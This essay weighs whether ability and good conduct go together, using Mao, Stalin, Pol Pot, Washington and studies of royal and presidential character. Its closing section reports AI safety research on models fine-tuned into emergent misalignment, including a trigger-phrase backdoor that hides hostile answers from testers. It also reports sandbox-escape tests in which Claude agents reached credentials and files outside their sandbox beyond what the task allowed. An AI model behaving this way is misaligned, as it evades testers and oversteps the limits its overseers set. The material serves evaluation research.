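Instead, the state collected more grain. *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, Bernstein's (2013) review of a collection of party documents, reports that the state took a record 39.7% of the crop in 1959–60, although output had fallen sharply. In 1957 it had taken about a quarter. The state sold some of the grain back to the countryside, but it still kept 28% of the crop. The national death rate rose from 10.8 per thousand in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960. In Anhui province it reached 68.6.

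A new campaign against rightists followed Lushan, and officials who had lied about their harvests now had to find the missing grain. They decided that peasants must be hiding it. In one county in Sichuan, a commune secretary announced that any official who refused to take part in beatings was himself a rightist. Bernstein writes that by May 1961 the party had admitted that 70% of the 3.65 million officials labelled in 1959–60, more than two and a half million people, had not deserved the label.

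People kept sending warnings, but these no longer got through. One county secretary in Guizhou had the police hold back 100 letters, including one to Mao from a propaganda official who was sentenced to hard labour for describing false harvest figures and mass starvation. Villagers in Sichuan walked to other counties to post their complaints. In October 1960 Mao received a report that 1.05 million people had died of hunger and violence in the prefecture of Xinyang. The news shocked him, and he blamed class enemies among the lower officials.

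### Earlier punishments

This pattern was visible well before 1959. In 1942, at the Communists' wartime base in Yan'an, Mao began a "rectification" of the party and encouraged members to criticise its faults. The writer Wang Shiwei published an essay complaining that senior officials got better food and clothes than everyone else. The party denounced him as a Trotskyist and arrested him, and guards executed him in 1947. In 1943 Mao's security chief, Kang Sheng, forced large numbers of members to confess to spying. Mao later apologised for the excesses, and investigators cleared most of the victims. Kang stayed in the leadership, and at Lushan he spoke against Peng's letter.

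In 1956–57 Mao again invited criticism, this time from the whole country, under the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom". In June 1957 he turned on the people who had responded, and the party labelled about 550,000 of them rightists. Historians disagree about whether the invitation was a trap from the start or Mao changed his mind when the criticism proved worse than he expected. Either way, people learned that it was dangerous to answer him honestly.

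The campaign soon affected food. Bernstein describes an internal summary from April 1958, before the communes existed, that reported acute shortages in 16 provinces and regions and 795 deaths in one county in Gansu. It also mentioned that local officials had been afraid of the rightist label. Senior leaders were afraid too. Mao had made Zhou Enlai criticise himself for trying to slow investment in 1956. On the day of Mao's speech at Lushan, Zhou discussed the shortages with Peng and others. Shanghai, for example, had only seven days' coal. When Peng asked why he didn't tell the conference, Zhou said that people might take it for defeatism and that he had learned to be careful.

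### How many died, and what Mao knew

Estimates of the deaths vary widely. The Chinese demographer Jiang Zhenghua estimated about 17 million, the American demographer Judith Banister 30 million, the journalist Yang Jisheng 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. At the other extreme, the mathematician Sun Jingxian puts the figure below four million and argues that most of the missing people had moved and were registered wrongly.

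The estimates differ partly because registers missed many deaths, and researchers correct for this in different ways. Researchers also disagree about the normal death rate, and only deaths above it count as famine deaths. In a population of about 660 million, the official rate of 25.4 per thousand in 1960 means 9.6 million extra deaths that year if the normal rate was 10.8, but only 6.9 million if it was 15. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, in *Great Leap into Famine*, objects that Dikötter's normal rate of 10 is implausibly low for such a poor country. Sun's figure is harder to believe than Dikötter's, because Xinyang alone accounts for a million deaths, and the official rate for Sichuan in 1960 implies about three million more deaths than usual.

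Historians also disagree about Mao's state of mind. Dikötter's *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010) calls the disaster a direct result of herding villagers into communes by force, and his book on the famine portrays Mao as well informed and indifferent. Much of the argument concerns Mao's remark in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Some scholars take this literally, while others think he was talking about cutting half of China's industrial projects. Bernstein regards it as hyperbole and points out that Mao worried that same spring about 25 million people at risk of starvation, but Bernstein adds that subordinates may have taken such talk as permission.

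Yang Jisheng, whose father starved, puts more weight on the system in his book *Tombstone*. In his account, every official had to please the one above him and could bully everyone below, so officials sent false reports to their superiors and used violence on the people under them. He does not excuse Mao, who led that system. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, used county records to argue against placing the responsibility squarely on Mao and the central leadership, though he agrees that their zealotry added significantly to the deaths. Local choices clearly mattered, since Shaanxi's death rate in 1960 was only 12.3 per thousand.

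Bad information probably explains much of Mao's failure to act in the winter of 1959–60, but it is a poor excuse because he had helped cause it. He had recognised in 1958 that officials sacrificed peasants for fear of being labelled rightists, and after Lushan he revived that fear in a harsher form. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* concludes that he wilfully ignored what he had learned. On that evidence, he persisted knowingly, which makes him a malign leader in the sense used here, even if he never wanted anyone to die.

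### Correction as something to observe

Harm done on purpose and harm continued after warnings deserve different moral verdicts, but someone deciding whether to give an agent power needs to predict both. Mao's ignorance of farming could have been a temporary problem, since Peng and others were telling him what had gone wrong. It became so deadly because he punished them and carried on. An observer could see this without knowing whether his motive was vanity, fear of a coup or faith in communism.

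A dislike of criticism, though, is far too common to be a useful warning sign, as is the rudeness Lenin complained of in Stalin. Refusing advice isn't enough of a warning sign either, because an agent that gave in to every objection would be useless and easy to manipulate. Mao was entitled to argue with Peng. An agent is much more worrying when it punishes the critic, leaves the evidence unexamined and then pushes the same policy harder, especially if nobody can overrule it.

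A tester could look for this in an AI system by giving it a long task, having someone bring it true evidence that the work is hurting people, and recording how it responds to the evidence and treats the person who brought it. The correction would have to come from someone else and threaten a goal the system is pursuing. In the months before Lushan, Mao was willing to lower targets and scold overzealous officials because the corrections were his own idea. A tester who saw only those months would have concluded that he learned from his mistakes.

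## Whether ability and good conduct go together in rulers

Stalin, Hitler and Mao are well known because they were able enough to win control of a large country and then did terrible things with it. A sample of such tyrants will therefore show plenty of ability, whatever the relationship between ability and conduct among rulers in general. These cases prove that one person can be both able and a mass murderer, which is all that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis requires. Deciding whether a high ability score should make an examiner more worried, less worried or neither requires evidence from other kinds of rulers, preferably many of them.

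### Pol Pot and George Washington

Pol Pot, born Saloth Sar, went from Cambodia to Paris in 1949 on a government scholarship to study radio electronics. He failed his exams, lost the scholarship and went home without a qualification. In April 1975 his Communist movement, the Khmer Rouge, captured the capital, Phnom Penh, and forced out its residents within days. The new government abolished money and demanded three tonnes of rice per hectare, when farmers had usually managed about one. By January 1979, when a Vietnamese army drove the Khmer Rouge out, execution, hunger, overwork and disease had killed between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people, a far larger share of the population than died under Stalin or Mao.

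Pol Pot's electronics exams in Paris were a narrow test, and he spent much of his time there at a Communist study group. He later ran a secret party for years, and people who met him remembered his gentle voice and considerable charm. He might have scored well on social cognition and on holding to a goal, but badly on learning and reasoning. He also judged risk dreadfully, provoking the invasion by raiding a much stronger neighbour. Someone worried only about brilliant tyrants would therefore have overlooked him.

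George Washington commanded the American army in the war of independence. By early 1783 Britain had lost, Congress could not pay its soldiers, and some officers were hinting that the army should use force to get its money. Washington talked them out of it in March, and in December he resigned his command and went home. He became president in 1789 and left in 1797 after two terms, although no law stopped him from standing again. Congress and the courts limited what he could do as president, so his conduct in 1783 is better evidence of his character. For several months he led the only serious armed force in the country, and its officers had a grievance he could have used.

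Washington also enslaved people for his whole adult life. When he died in 1799, 317 enslaved people lived on his estate, and he owned 123 of them. His will freed those 123, but only after his wife's death. When Ona Judge, a young woman enslaved in his household, escaped in 1796, he tried to get her back. He behaved very well towards a Congress he could have overthrown, but very badly towards people who had no power. A single grade for his morality would hide that difference.

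With one more president, these rulers fill every box of a table of ability and conduct:

| | Caused mass death | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Able, on most of the evidence | Stalin, Mao | Washington |
| Weak, on important parts of the evidence | Pol Pot | Warren Harding |

Harding, president from 1921 to 1923, was a friendly man whom historians usually rank near the bottom of presidents for intellect. He let the socialist Eugene Debs out of prison, but several of his friends stole from the government. The table has a name in each box, which shows that all four combinations of ability and conduct occur, but not how often. It would look the same if 90% of able rulers were decent or if only 10% were.

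### Grading Europe's royal families

The American biologist Frederick Adams Woods tried to measure whether ability and good conduct go together in royal families. He published his study in Popular Science Monthly in 1902–03 and as a book, *Mental and Moral Heredity in Royalty*, in 1906. According to McCann and Fiorito's *An "American Galton"* (2025), he included every blood relative in each family about whom he could find anything, 832 people in all. Relying mostly on biographical dictionaries, he graded each person from 1 to 10 for intellect and again for morality.

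Woods based his grades on the adjectives other writers had used. He summed up Carlos III of Spain as "enlightened, efficient, just, and sincere", and Carlos II as an "imbecile". *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2020), an economic study that builds on his data, reports that Woods found mental and moral ability strongly correlated and concluded that both were heritable. A correlation of 1 means that two qualities rise and fall exactly together, 0 that they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 that one falls exactly as the other rises.

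The psychologist Edward Thorndike also concluded, in his 1936 article "The Relation Between Intellect and Morality in Rulers", that the abler royals tended to be the better ones. His student Edith Osburn twice read the entries on about 400 of Woods's people in the same six biographical dictionaries that Woods had used, and five more assistants graded the same people independently. According to Ottinger and Voigtländer's *Supplement to History's Masters*, the final sample was over 300, and the different graders' marks for intellect, including Woods's, correlated at between 0.73 and 0.82. Thorndike continued to look for related qualities in biographies in *Traits of personality and their intercorrelations as shown in biographies* (1950). *The IQ Halo effect*, an online collection of research on intelligence, quotes his general view: "All good things tend to go together, as do all bad ones."

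The royal grades are weak evidence that ability and good conduct go together in rulers. If the two did go together, a high score on DeepMind's ten faculties would be some reassurance.

Both grades came from the same few paragraphs of prose, and a biographer's admiration or contempt for a king will probably affect how he describes both the king's intelligence and his morals. Thorndike had identified this problem in 1920, when he found that army officers who rated their men on separate qualities gave marks that agreed too closely to be believed. Ratings for physique and intelligence, for example, correlated at 0.31. He called this the "halo" effect because one good quality seemed to raise the marks for the others.

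The entry on Peter III of Russia shows how a bad reputation could lower a ruler's marks for both ability and morals. Woods described him as "weak, dissolute, violent", which gives him a low mark for each. His bad reputation owed much to the memoirs of his wife, Catherine the Great, who overthrew him in 1762 after he had reigned for six months. Historians have since revised it, as Ottinger and Voigtländer note in their supplement. Their research assistant, working from modern encyclopedias, gave him the opposite mark for ability.

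The assistant could reach a clear judgement on 171 of the rulers in Woods's later book, *The Influence of Monarchs* (1913), which used only three grades. Those judgements matched Woods's in 98 cases and were the opposite in 20, a correlation of 0.52. Ottinger and Voigtländer consider this high agreement. The correlation is well below Thorndike's 0.73 to 0.82, although the samples and scales differ. One reason may be that Thorndike's graders read the same dictionaries as Woods. Graders who share sources can agree because they understand the same adjectives in the same way, even if those adjectives are inaccurate.

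Biographers find more to praise in people they know more about. In the 1920s the psychologist Catharine Cox estimated the IQs of 301 eminent people from records of their youth, and found that the more intelligent were also the more eminent. Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his own publications, summarises his 1976 reanalysis, which found that this correlation came mainly from differences in when the people had lived, and also from differences in how reliable the data were. Something similar could easily affect the grades given to royals, because a prince who died obscure at 25 leaves little evidence of either intellect or kindness.

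The 832 relatives also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because brothers grew up at one court, with the same tutors and the same hostile or flattering chroniclers. Woods admitted that he couldn't fully separate heredity from surroundings, since the people with the worst morals had mostly lived at degenerate courts. He still put heredity's share in morality at more than half. The statistician Udny Yule, reviewing the book in 1906, called Woods's dismissal of environment "extreme and untenable".

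Woods also had strong views about what the answer should be. He was a leading eugenicist who wanted to improve the human race by controlling who had children, and Thorndike was a eugenicist too. The preface to the 1906 book says that "the negro question" and self-government for Filipinos awaited a scientific answer about heredity. A finding that clever families were also good families suited this programme, and in the original study Woods had assigned both sets of grades himself.

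The halo effect inflates the correlation, but random errors in grading shrink it. If each grade were about half noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. The royal data could therefore reflect a strong link, a weak one or perhaps none.

### Intelligence and the Dark Triad

Modern psychologists can measure ability and character separately, with an intelligence test and a personality questionnaire. The traits they have studied most are known as the Dark Triad: narcissism (self-importance and a craving for admiration), Machiavellianism (cold, calculating manipulation of others) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). Some researchers add sadism and call the set the Dark Tetrad. Questionnaires for these traits, which researchers now also give to AI systems, ask people how far they agree with statements about themselves.

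*A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) pooled 48 independent samples and found correlations close to zero between intelligence and exploitative personality traits. This gave little support to either the "evil genius" hypothesis, that exploitative people tend to be brighter than average, or the idea that less intelligent people turn to manipulation to compensate. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of psychopathy alone and found that psychopathic people were very slightly less intelligent, with a correlation of −0.07. Within psychopathy, glibness and manipulation were associated with slightly higher intelligence, and lack of feeling with slightly lower.

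These results fit badly with Thorndike's maxim, but they concern traits, and conduct may relate to ability differently. *The IQ Halo effect* argues that people with higher IQs more often act in ways that have good consequences, and it is well established that they commit fewer crimes that police record. A clever person usually has more to lose from robbing a shop and better ways to get money, but these reasons to avoid crime don't apply to a ruler who controls the police.

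The samples also contain few people like Stalin. Most participants are students or other volunteers, and some are prisoners. A very manipulative person also has good reason to understate their manipulativeness when answering. Like the test at Nuremberg, the intelligence tests leave out persuasion and long-term planning. If those skills correlate with manipulativeness more strongly than skill at arranging blocks into patterns does, a test suite that includes social cognition might slightly favour manipulators, while an ordinary IQ test would not.

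### Greatness, success and personality

Researchers again have to judge from a distance when they study people who actually held power. For *King of the Mountain* (2002), the psychiatrist Arnold Ludwig collected information on the 1,941 people who ruled independent countries during the twentieth century, and he had enough detail on 377 of them to study their lives closely. He also devised a Political Greatness Scale, which gives points for achievements such as founding a country, gaining territory, winning wars, staying in power, reshaping society and leaving an ideology behind. Setting a moral example is one of its eleven items.

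Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, scored highest, with 31 points. Mao and Franklin Roosevelt, the president who brought in Social Security, each scored 30, and Stalin, who was responsible for the Great Terror, scored 29. Ludwig meant the scale to measure how much of a mark a ruler left on the world, and it does, so Stalin's score isn't praise. But a ruler can earn several kinds of points by doing things that kill people, such as conquering neighbours or remaking a society by force. That is partly why mass murderers rank high, so their scores are poor evidence that they were unusually able. They are better evidence that a measure of achievement can't stand in for a measure of conduct.

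Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who studies historical figures statistically, similarly found that the most famous of 342 European monarchs tended to be either very virtuous or very wicked. Morally ordinary monarchs attracted less notice.

American presidents have been studied this way more than any other rulers. Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, openness, intellectual brilliance, and leadership*, estimated IQs for 42 of them. He had Cox's estimates for only eight, so he filled the gaps statistically from published ratings of "intellectual brilliance" (39 presidents) and openness to experience (32). The estimates correlated with evaluations of how well the presidents had led. Rubenzer (2004), in *New Study*, asked 120 biographers to complete personality questionnaires about their subjects, and similarly found that rated intelligence was among nine qualities that predicted historians'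 judgments of presidential success.

Historians can rank a president as great even if he did serious wrong. Washington and Jefferson both enslaved people, and both do well in these rankings. An older study, Simonton's (1986) *Presidential personality*, is more relevant to whether intelligence and scruples go together. It reduced a long checklist of adjectives to 14 factors, including Intellectual Brilliance and Machiavellianism. Because these were separate factors, the adjectives that marked a president as brilliant were largely different from those that marked him as devious. With only 39 presidents, the study can't rule out a modest correlation, positive or negative.

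Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) used the biographers' ratings to estimate psychopathic traits in 42 presidents. Fearless dominance, their term for a boldness found in some psychopaths, was associated with better ratings for leadership and persuasiveness. Impulsive, antisocial tendencies were not linked to better ratings and had some association with scandals and other failures. A total score for psychopathy can therefore mislead, because it combines a tendency that helps in office with one that hurts.

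None of those presidents was a dictator. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compared autocrats with other politicians using expert ratings of 157 leaders who had competed in elections around the world. The experts rated the 14 autocrats as less agreeable, less emotionally stable and higher on the Dark Triad than the rest. This is probably right about some of them, but with only 14 autocrats, any average difference from the other 143 leaders has a margin of error of a little over half a standard deviation each way. (About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The experts also knew which leaders jailed journalists, and this very likely affected their ratings for callousness. The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to give a professional opinion of a public figure they have not examined, largely because of such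 problems.

### What a correlation of 0.3 would buy

Suppose, to be generous to Woods and Thorndike, that the true correlation between ability and morality is 0.3. Suppose also that both follow the usual bell curve, so that most people are near the average and few are at the extremes. Among people in the top tenth for ability, the average is 1.755 standard deviations above the public's. Their average morality is then 0.3 times as far up:

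0.3 × 1.755 ≈ 0.53

The able are better than the public on average, by about half a standard deviation. But their morality still varies almost as much as everyone else's, so many of them fall below the public's average. For someone whose ability is *x*, the chance of this is

P(below average morality | *x*) = Φ(−0.3*x* / √(1 − 0.3²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Averaged over everyone in the top tenth, this comes to 29%. With no correlation it would be 50%. Even if the correlation were 0.6, which few people would now defend, about 10% of the most able would still be worse than average.

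Below-average morality is a long way from tyranny, however. A tester cares more about the worst few, and there the size of the correlation matters a great deal:

| Correlation of ability with morality | Share of the top tenth with below-average morality | Share of the top tenth from the worst 1% for morality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.07 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 0.15% |

If ability and good conduct correlated at 0.3, a high ability score would cut the chance of meeting someone from the worst 1% in conduct to about a seventh. That is a larger reduction than a correlation of 0.3 might suggest, and it counts against the claim that ability scores are no evidence at all about character. If the correlation were only 0.07, the size of the one between psychopathy and intelligence, the same score would cut the chance by less than a third.

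The second figure seems the better guess, because it comes from separate tests of the two qualities and doesn't depend on biographers' descriptions. Neither figure should be trusted at the extremes, because the bell curve is an assumption and nobody has measured enough mass murderers to check whether it holds for them. Even at a correlation of 0.3, a country of 10 million adults would have about 1,500 people in both the top tenth for ability and the worst hundredth for morality, and any one of them could do great harm with control of the army.

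### Who gets to the top

Malevolent people may be more likely than others to reach office, partly because they try harder, as David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in their 2020 essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They start from dictators who showed strong Dark Tetrad traits, including Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot, then cite studies suggesting that people with such traits are overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. This could be because narcissists and Machiavellians want power and fame more than other people do, and because some of their habits, such as lying fluently and discarding allies, may help them get it. Althaus and Baumann conclude that it would be very useful to have better tests for these traits that a clever candidate could not fool.

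The list of dictators is weak support because it selects the people who did the most harm. Studies of ordinary workplaces and groups avoid this problem and find smaller effects. Grijalva and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, and found that narcissists were no better than others at leading. Landay and colleagues (2019) pooled 92 samples and found a correlation of about 0.07 between psychopathy and becoming a leader.

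Small correlations can still matter at the very top. If the 0.07 correlation between psychopathy and becoming a leader held at the extremes, the most psychopathic 1% of people would hold about 1.6% of the top 1% of leadership positions. For narcissism, with a correlation of 0.16, the share would be nearly 3%. Psychopaths' slightly lower intelligence reduces their share of the most able people to about 0.7%, but their greater success in becoming leaders multiplies that by about 1.6, giving 1.1%, close to their 1% share of the population. This rough calculation treats the two effects as independent, but it suggests that very callous people could be about as common among able people in power as among everyone else.

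One reader of the essay asked why people put up with traits in a leader that they dislike in an acquaintance, and offered two answers. Ruthless people might be useful because they take risks and frighten rivals, or they might be parasites who are good at pushing aside more helpful people and taking the credit. If they are useful, a party that excludes ruthless candidates will lose to one that welcomes them, and both parties will end up with ruthless leaders that neither wanted. If they are parasites, a party can drop them and do better. Grijalva's finding that narcissists rise to leadership but lead no better than others fits the second answer, at least in peacetime workplaces.

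Another reader thought that companies now reward cruelty less than they did a century ago, when the management theorist Frederick Taylor could compare the ideal pig-iron handler to an ox. The reader argued that firms that depend on skilled staff do better under bosses people want to work for, and that decency is hard to fake for decades. The reply was that executives may only have got better at public relations. Both points are plausible, and much probably depends on whether mistreated workers can leave, as skilled engineers can but Soviet peasants could not.

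Other readers worried about witch hunts, since a tyrant could easily accuse his opponents of being malevolent, and about decent people refusing to take a test that might brand them for life. One of them suggested a milder label, such as "too risky for great power", which would keep someone out of the presidency without driving away their friends. Lenin's advice about Stalin took that form. Later writers on the same danger have doubted whether the Dark Tetrad is the right list of traits. Spite, an inability to forgive and fanatical belief might be as dangerous. Mao's faith in communism, for example, did at least as much harm as his vanity. Someone with any of these traits could still score low on all four in the Tetrad.

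In the same exchange, one of the essay's authors suggested that Stalin and Mao rose partly by seeming more modest and less capable than they were. Trotsky's contempt for Stalin as a mediocrity fits this. If the suggestion is right, Stalin's rivals underestimated his ability as well as his ruthlessness, and their low opinion of his ability helped protect him.

*Dictators look more trustworthy than monarchs* (Hedrih, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers from French universities showed people the faces of undemocratic rulers. The volunteers thought the dictators looked more trustworthy than the monarchs, but no more competent or attractive. This is roughly what one would expect if a trustworthy face helps people gain power, since dictators have to win supporters on the way up while monarchs inherit their position. However, the researchers chose which dictators to include, and a dictator's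 staff tend to choose which photographs survive.

### How selection changes the correlation

Selection for office can also reverse the relationship between ability and morality, even when no individual changes. Suppose again that the two correlate at 0.3 in the public, and compare three countries. In the first, voters add each candidate's ability to their morality, and the tenth with the highest totals take office. In the second, people win office through a dirty contest in which ability helps as much as scruples hurt, so the top tenth on ability minus morality take office. In the third, people inherit office regardless of their ability or morality.

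| How people get office | Average morality of office-holders, compared with the public | Correlation of ability with morality among them |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reward ability and morality | 1.4 standard deviations higher | −0.52 |
| A contest rewards ability and ruthlessness | 1.0 standard deviation lower | +0.83 |
| Birth | The same | +0.30 |

The country with the worst rulers has the strongest positive link between ability and goodness among them. A dull person can win its dirty contest for power only by being extremely ruthless, while a brilliant one can win with a few scruples left, so the brighter rulers are less bad. A researcher who studied only these rulers would find that able leaders behave better and might recommend choosing the most able, without noticing that almost all of them were worse than the people they ruled. The link is reversed in the first country, where candidates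 with modest gifts got in by being unusually honest and less honest ones by being unusually gifted, so among its decent politicians the more talented tend to be less honest.

This affects every research finding about presidents, dictators and the defendants at Nuremberg, all of whom had passed some sort of selection. Woods's sample was good in this respect, because most royals got their positions by birth, as in the third country, and he included the relatives who never reigned. With two independent sets of graders and better sources, his old tables might have been more informative than the modern ratings of elected politicians.

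### Whether a ruler's abilities matter at all

Someone might object that this is irrelevant because rulers owe their power to institutions. Pol Pot took Phnom Penh with an army that had grown because of peasant anger at American bombing, the support of Cambodia's deposed prince, Sihanouk, and weapons from China. His exam results had nothing to do with it. On this view, a mediocre man in charge of a secret police is far more dangerous than a genius without one, and testing either man's mind is a waste of time.

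Ottinger and Voigtländer tested part of this with 339 reigns in 13 European states, from about 1000 to 1800. They wanted to know whether able monarchs made their states do better or whether historians simply call the rulers of successful states able. To separate the two, they used the inbreeding of royal families, who married their relatives for centuries. Inbreeding tends to damage children's mental development. Carlos II's parents were uncle and niece, but earlier marriages between relatives made him as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. Nobody at the time knew how much damage had built up, so some countries got less able rulers than others more or less by accident.

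"History's Masters" (Ottinger and Voigtländer) estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability expanded the state's territory by 16% and its urban population by 14%. But ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other bodies seriously limited the monarch. This second result is much less certain, because limited monarchs were only about 5% of the sample, or some 17 reigns. Jones and Olken (2005) had already found, from the natural and accidental deaths of leaders since the Second World War, that changes of leader affect economic growth, mainly in autocracies.

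So the objection is right only for constrained rulers. The study's outcomes need careful interpretation, because an extra 16% of territory counts as success however the king gained it. The study also found that abler monarchs took part in fewer international wars, although they won more of their battles. This is limited evidence that ability reduces some kinds of harm, but a king may avoid a war because he expects to lose it.

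Institutions belong in the formula from the first section. If *k* stands for the power that an agent's position gives it, expected harm is

*h* = *H*(*c*, *p*, *k*)

and a test that measures only capability *c* now leaves out two things instead of one. This makes the ability score less informative than before, because the same clever and callous person might be a harmless nuisance in one job and a catastrophe in another. It also explains why Washington's conduct in 1783 is such good evidence, since he had a great deal of *k* and gave it up.

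A ruler's power can change during his reign, however. In the working-paper version of their study, Ottinger and Voigtländer record the limits on each monarch in the year before he came to the throne. This suits their purpose because a ruler's own success might change those limits. But it leaves out rulers like Hitler and Stalin, who took power away from the people meant to restrain them, and they are the most important case for judging danger. Limits on a ruler reduce the harm from choosing the wrong person as long as that person does not set out to remove them, and nobody can tell from an ability score whether they will.

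## AI systems of similar ability that behave differently

Researchers can make two copies of a language model, train each on a different small set of examples, and ask both the same questions. If the copies are about equally able but only one gives cruel answers, then pairs like agents A and B in the first section exist. Historians have no such test for how much of the Terror came from Stalin's character, because they can't rerun his career with a gentler man in his place.

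### One model, trained two ways

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, meaning they continued its training on a small, specialised set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and an assistant supplied code with a security hole, without any warning. The examples had nothing to do with politics, violence or the future of AI.

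The researchers then asked the model about other topics. On eight questions they had selected, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and one proposed a dinner party with Goebbels and Göring. Misalignment is a tendency to act against what developers and users want. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment because it went far beyond what they had trained the model to do.

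They also trained two copies as controls. One learned from secure code and gave no such answers. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user requested that code for a good reason, such as a computer security class. That copy stayed well behaved too, so the insecure code alone can't have been the cause. A likely explanation is that the original examples showed an assistant quietly harming someone who trusted it, and the model learned to act like that kind of assistant in general.

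In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed it.

All the copies began with identical abilities, so they were much more closely matched than any two rulers. But fine-tuning can damage a model, and the damage alone may make it say strange things, so Betley's team discounted incoherent answers. Edward Turner and colleagues later got a cleaner result by training smaller models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and about 99% were coherent. A model could still give coherent answers after losing much of its mathematical ability, so these experiments make equal ability likely but don't establish it.

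*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, changed much less, falling from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers then tried to repair the model by steering it, which means adjusting its internal activity while it runs, without more training. Two methods of steering it towards honesty raised its honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, both higher than before the harmful training, but it still gave misaligned answers 24.2% and 20.8% of the time. The steered model would therefore have scored higher than the original on a test of honesty alone, even though it was far more harmful.

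The damage is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a fine-tuned model behaves badly on some questions and much less so on others, so a short test could easily miss the problem. They tried several training schedules to teach the narrow task equally well with less general harm, but found no strong examples. However, the model's internal activity as it read a question before any harmful training helped predict how badly it would answer that question after fine-tuning. This might one day give testers an early warning, although the study tested it on damage the researchers had caused themselves.

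### Claude models in a weakened sandbox

Betley's model gave bad answers, but it had no way to act on them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tested what its models do when they can act. An AI agent that runs commands and edits files usually works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which an agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help it finish the task.

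*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Every model therefore faces the same temptations, such as a file or a credential like a password. Nobody tells the agent that it may leave, and some scenarios add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. All the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts in its products.

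According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade-press report, the test distinguishes three kinds of agent behaviour: trying to reach something outside, using what is found there, and using it when no reasonable reading of the task allows that. Anthropic calls the third "misaligned use". Claude Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and the three Claude 5.5 models, the rates were between 0.6% and 1.6%.

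Faisal also reports a separate escape test of more than 1,800 scenarios, which counted how often a model used material from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios (about 700), Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (about 56) and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios, which could easily be chance.

If the newer models were less able, their good conduct might only mean that they couldn't find the way out. But they are at least as good as the older ones at finding and exploiting security flaws:

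| Model | Ability in computer security | Misaligned use in Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Very strong | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Equal to or better than Mythos 5 | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | Equal to or better than Mythos 5.1 | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Found more known flaws than Opus 5.5 | 0.6–1.6% |

The comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, and the Opus 5.5 comparison comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the last comparison. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 security flaws that other people had already published, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, also judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above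 Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are the closest match in ability. They differ only modestly on biological and chemical tasks, and Opus 5.5 is level or slightly ahead in AI research. Yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside material at least about eight times as often, a difference that ability doesn't explain. These scores cover far less than the ten faculties in DeepMind's profile, but they include the skills an agent needs to escape a sandbox.

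The results also don't show that more capable models behave better, although the table might suggest it. Anthropic was working to fix this problem as its models improved. 杨 reports that, according to Anthropic, training on boundaries probably helped, but the company has not fully established why the newer models do better. A developer that trained only for ability might have produced very different results.

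Opus 5.5 is not better behaved in every way. In Anthropic's tests of models as agents, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model tested. It is quite good at staying within its own limits but relatively poor at refusing malicious users, so a single grade for its conduct would be misleading, as would a single grade for Washington's morality.

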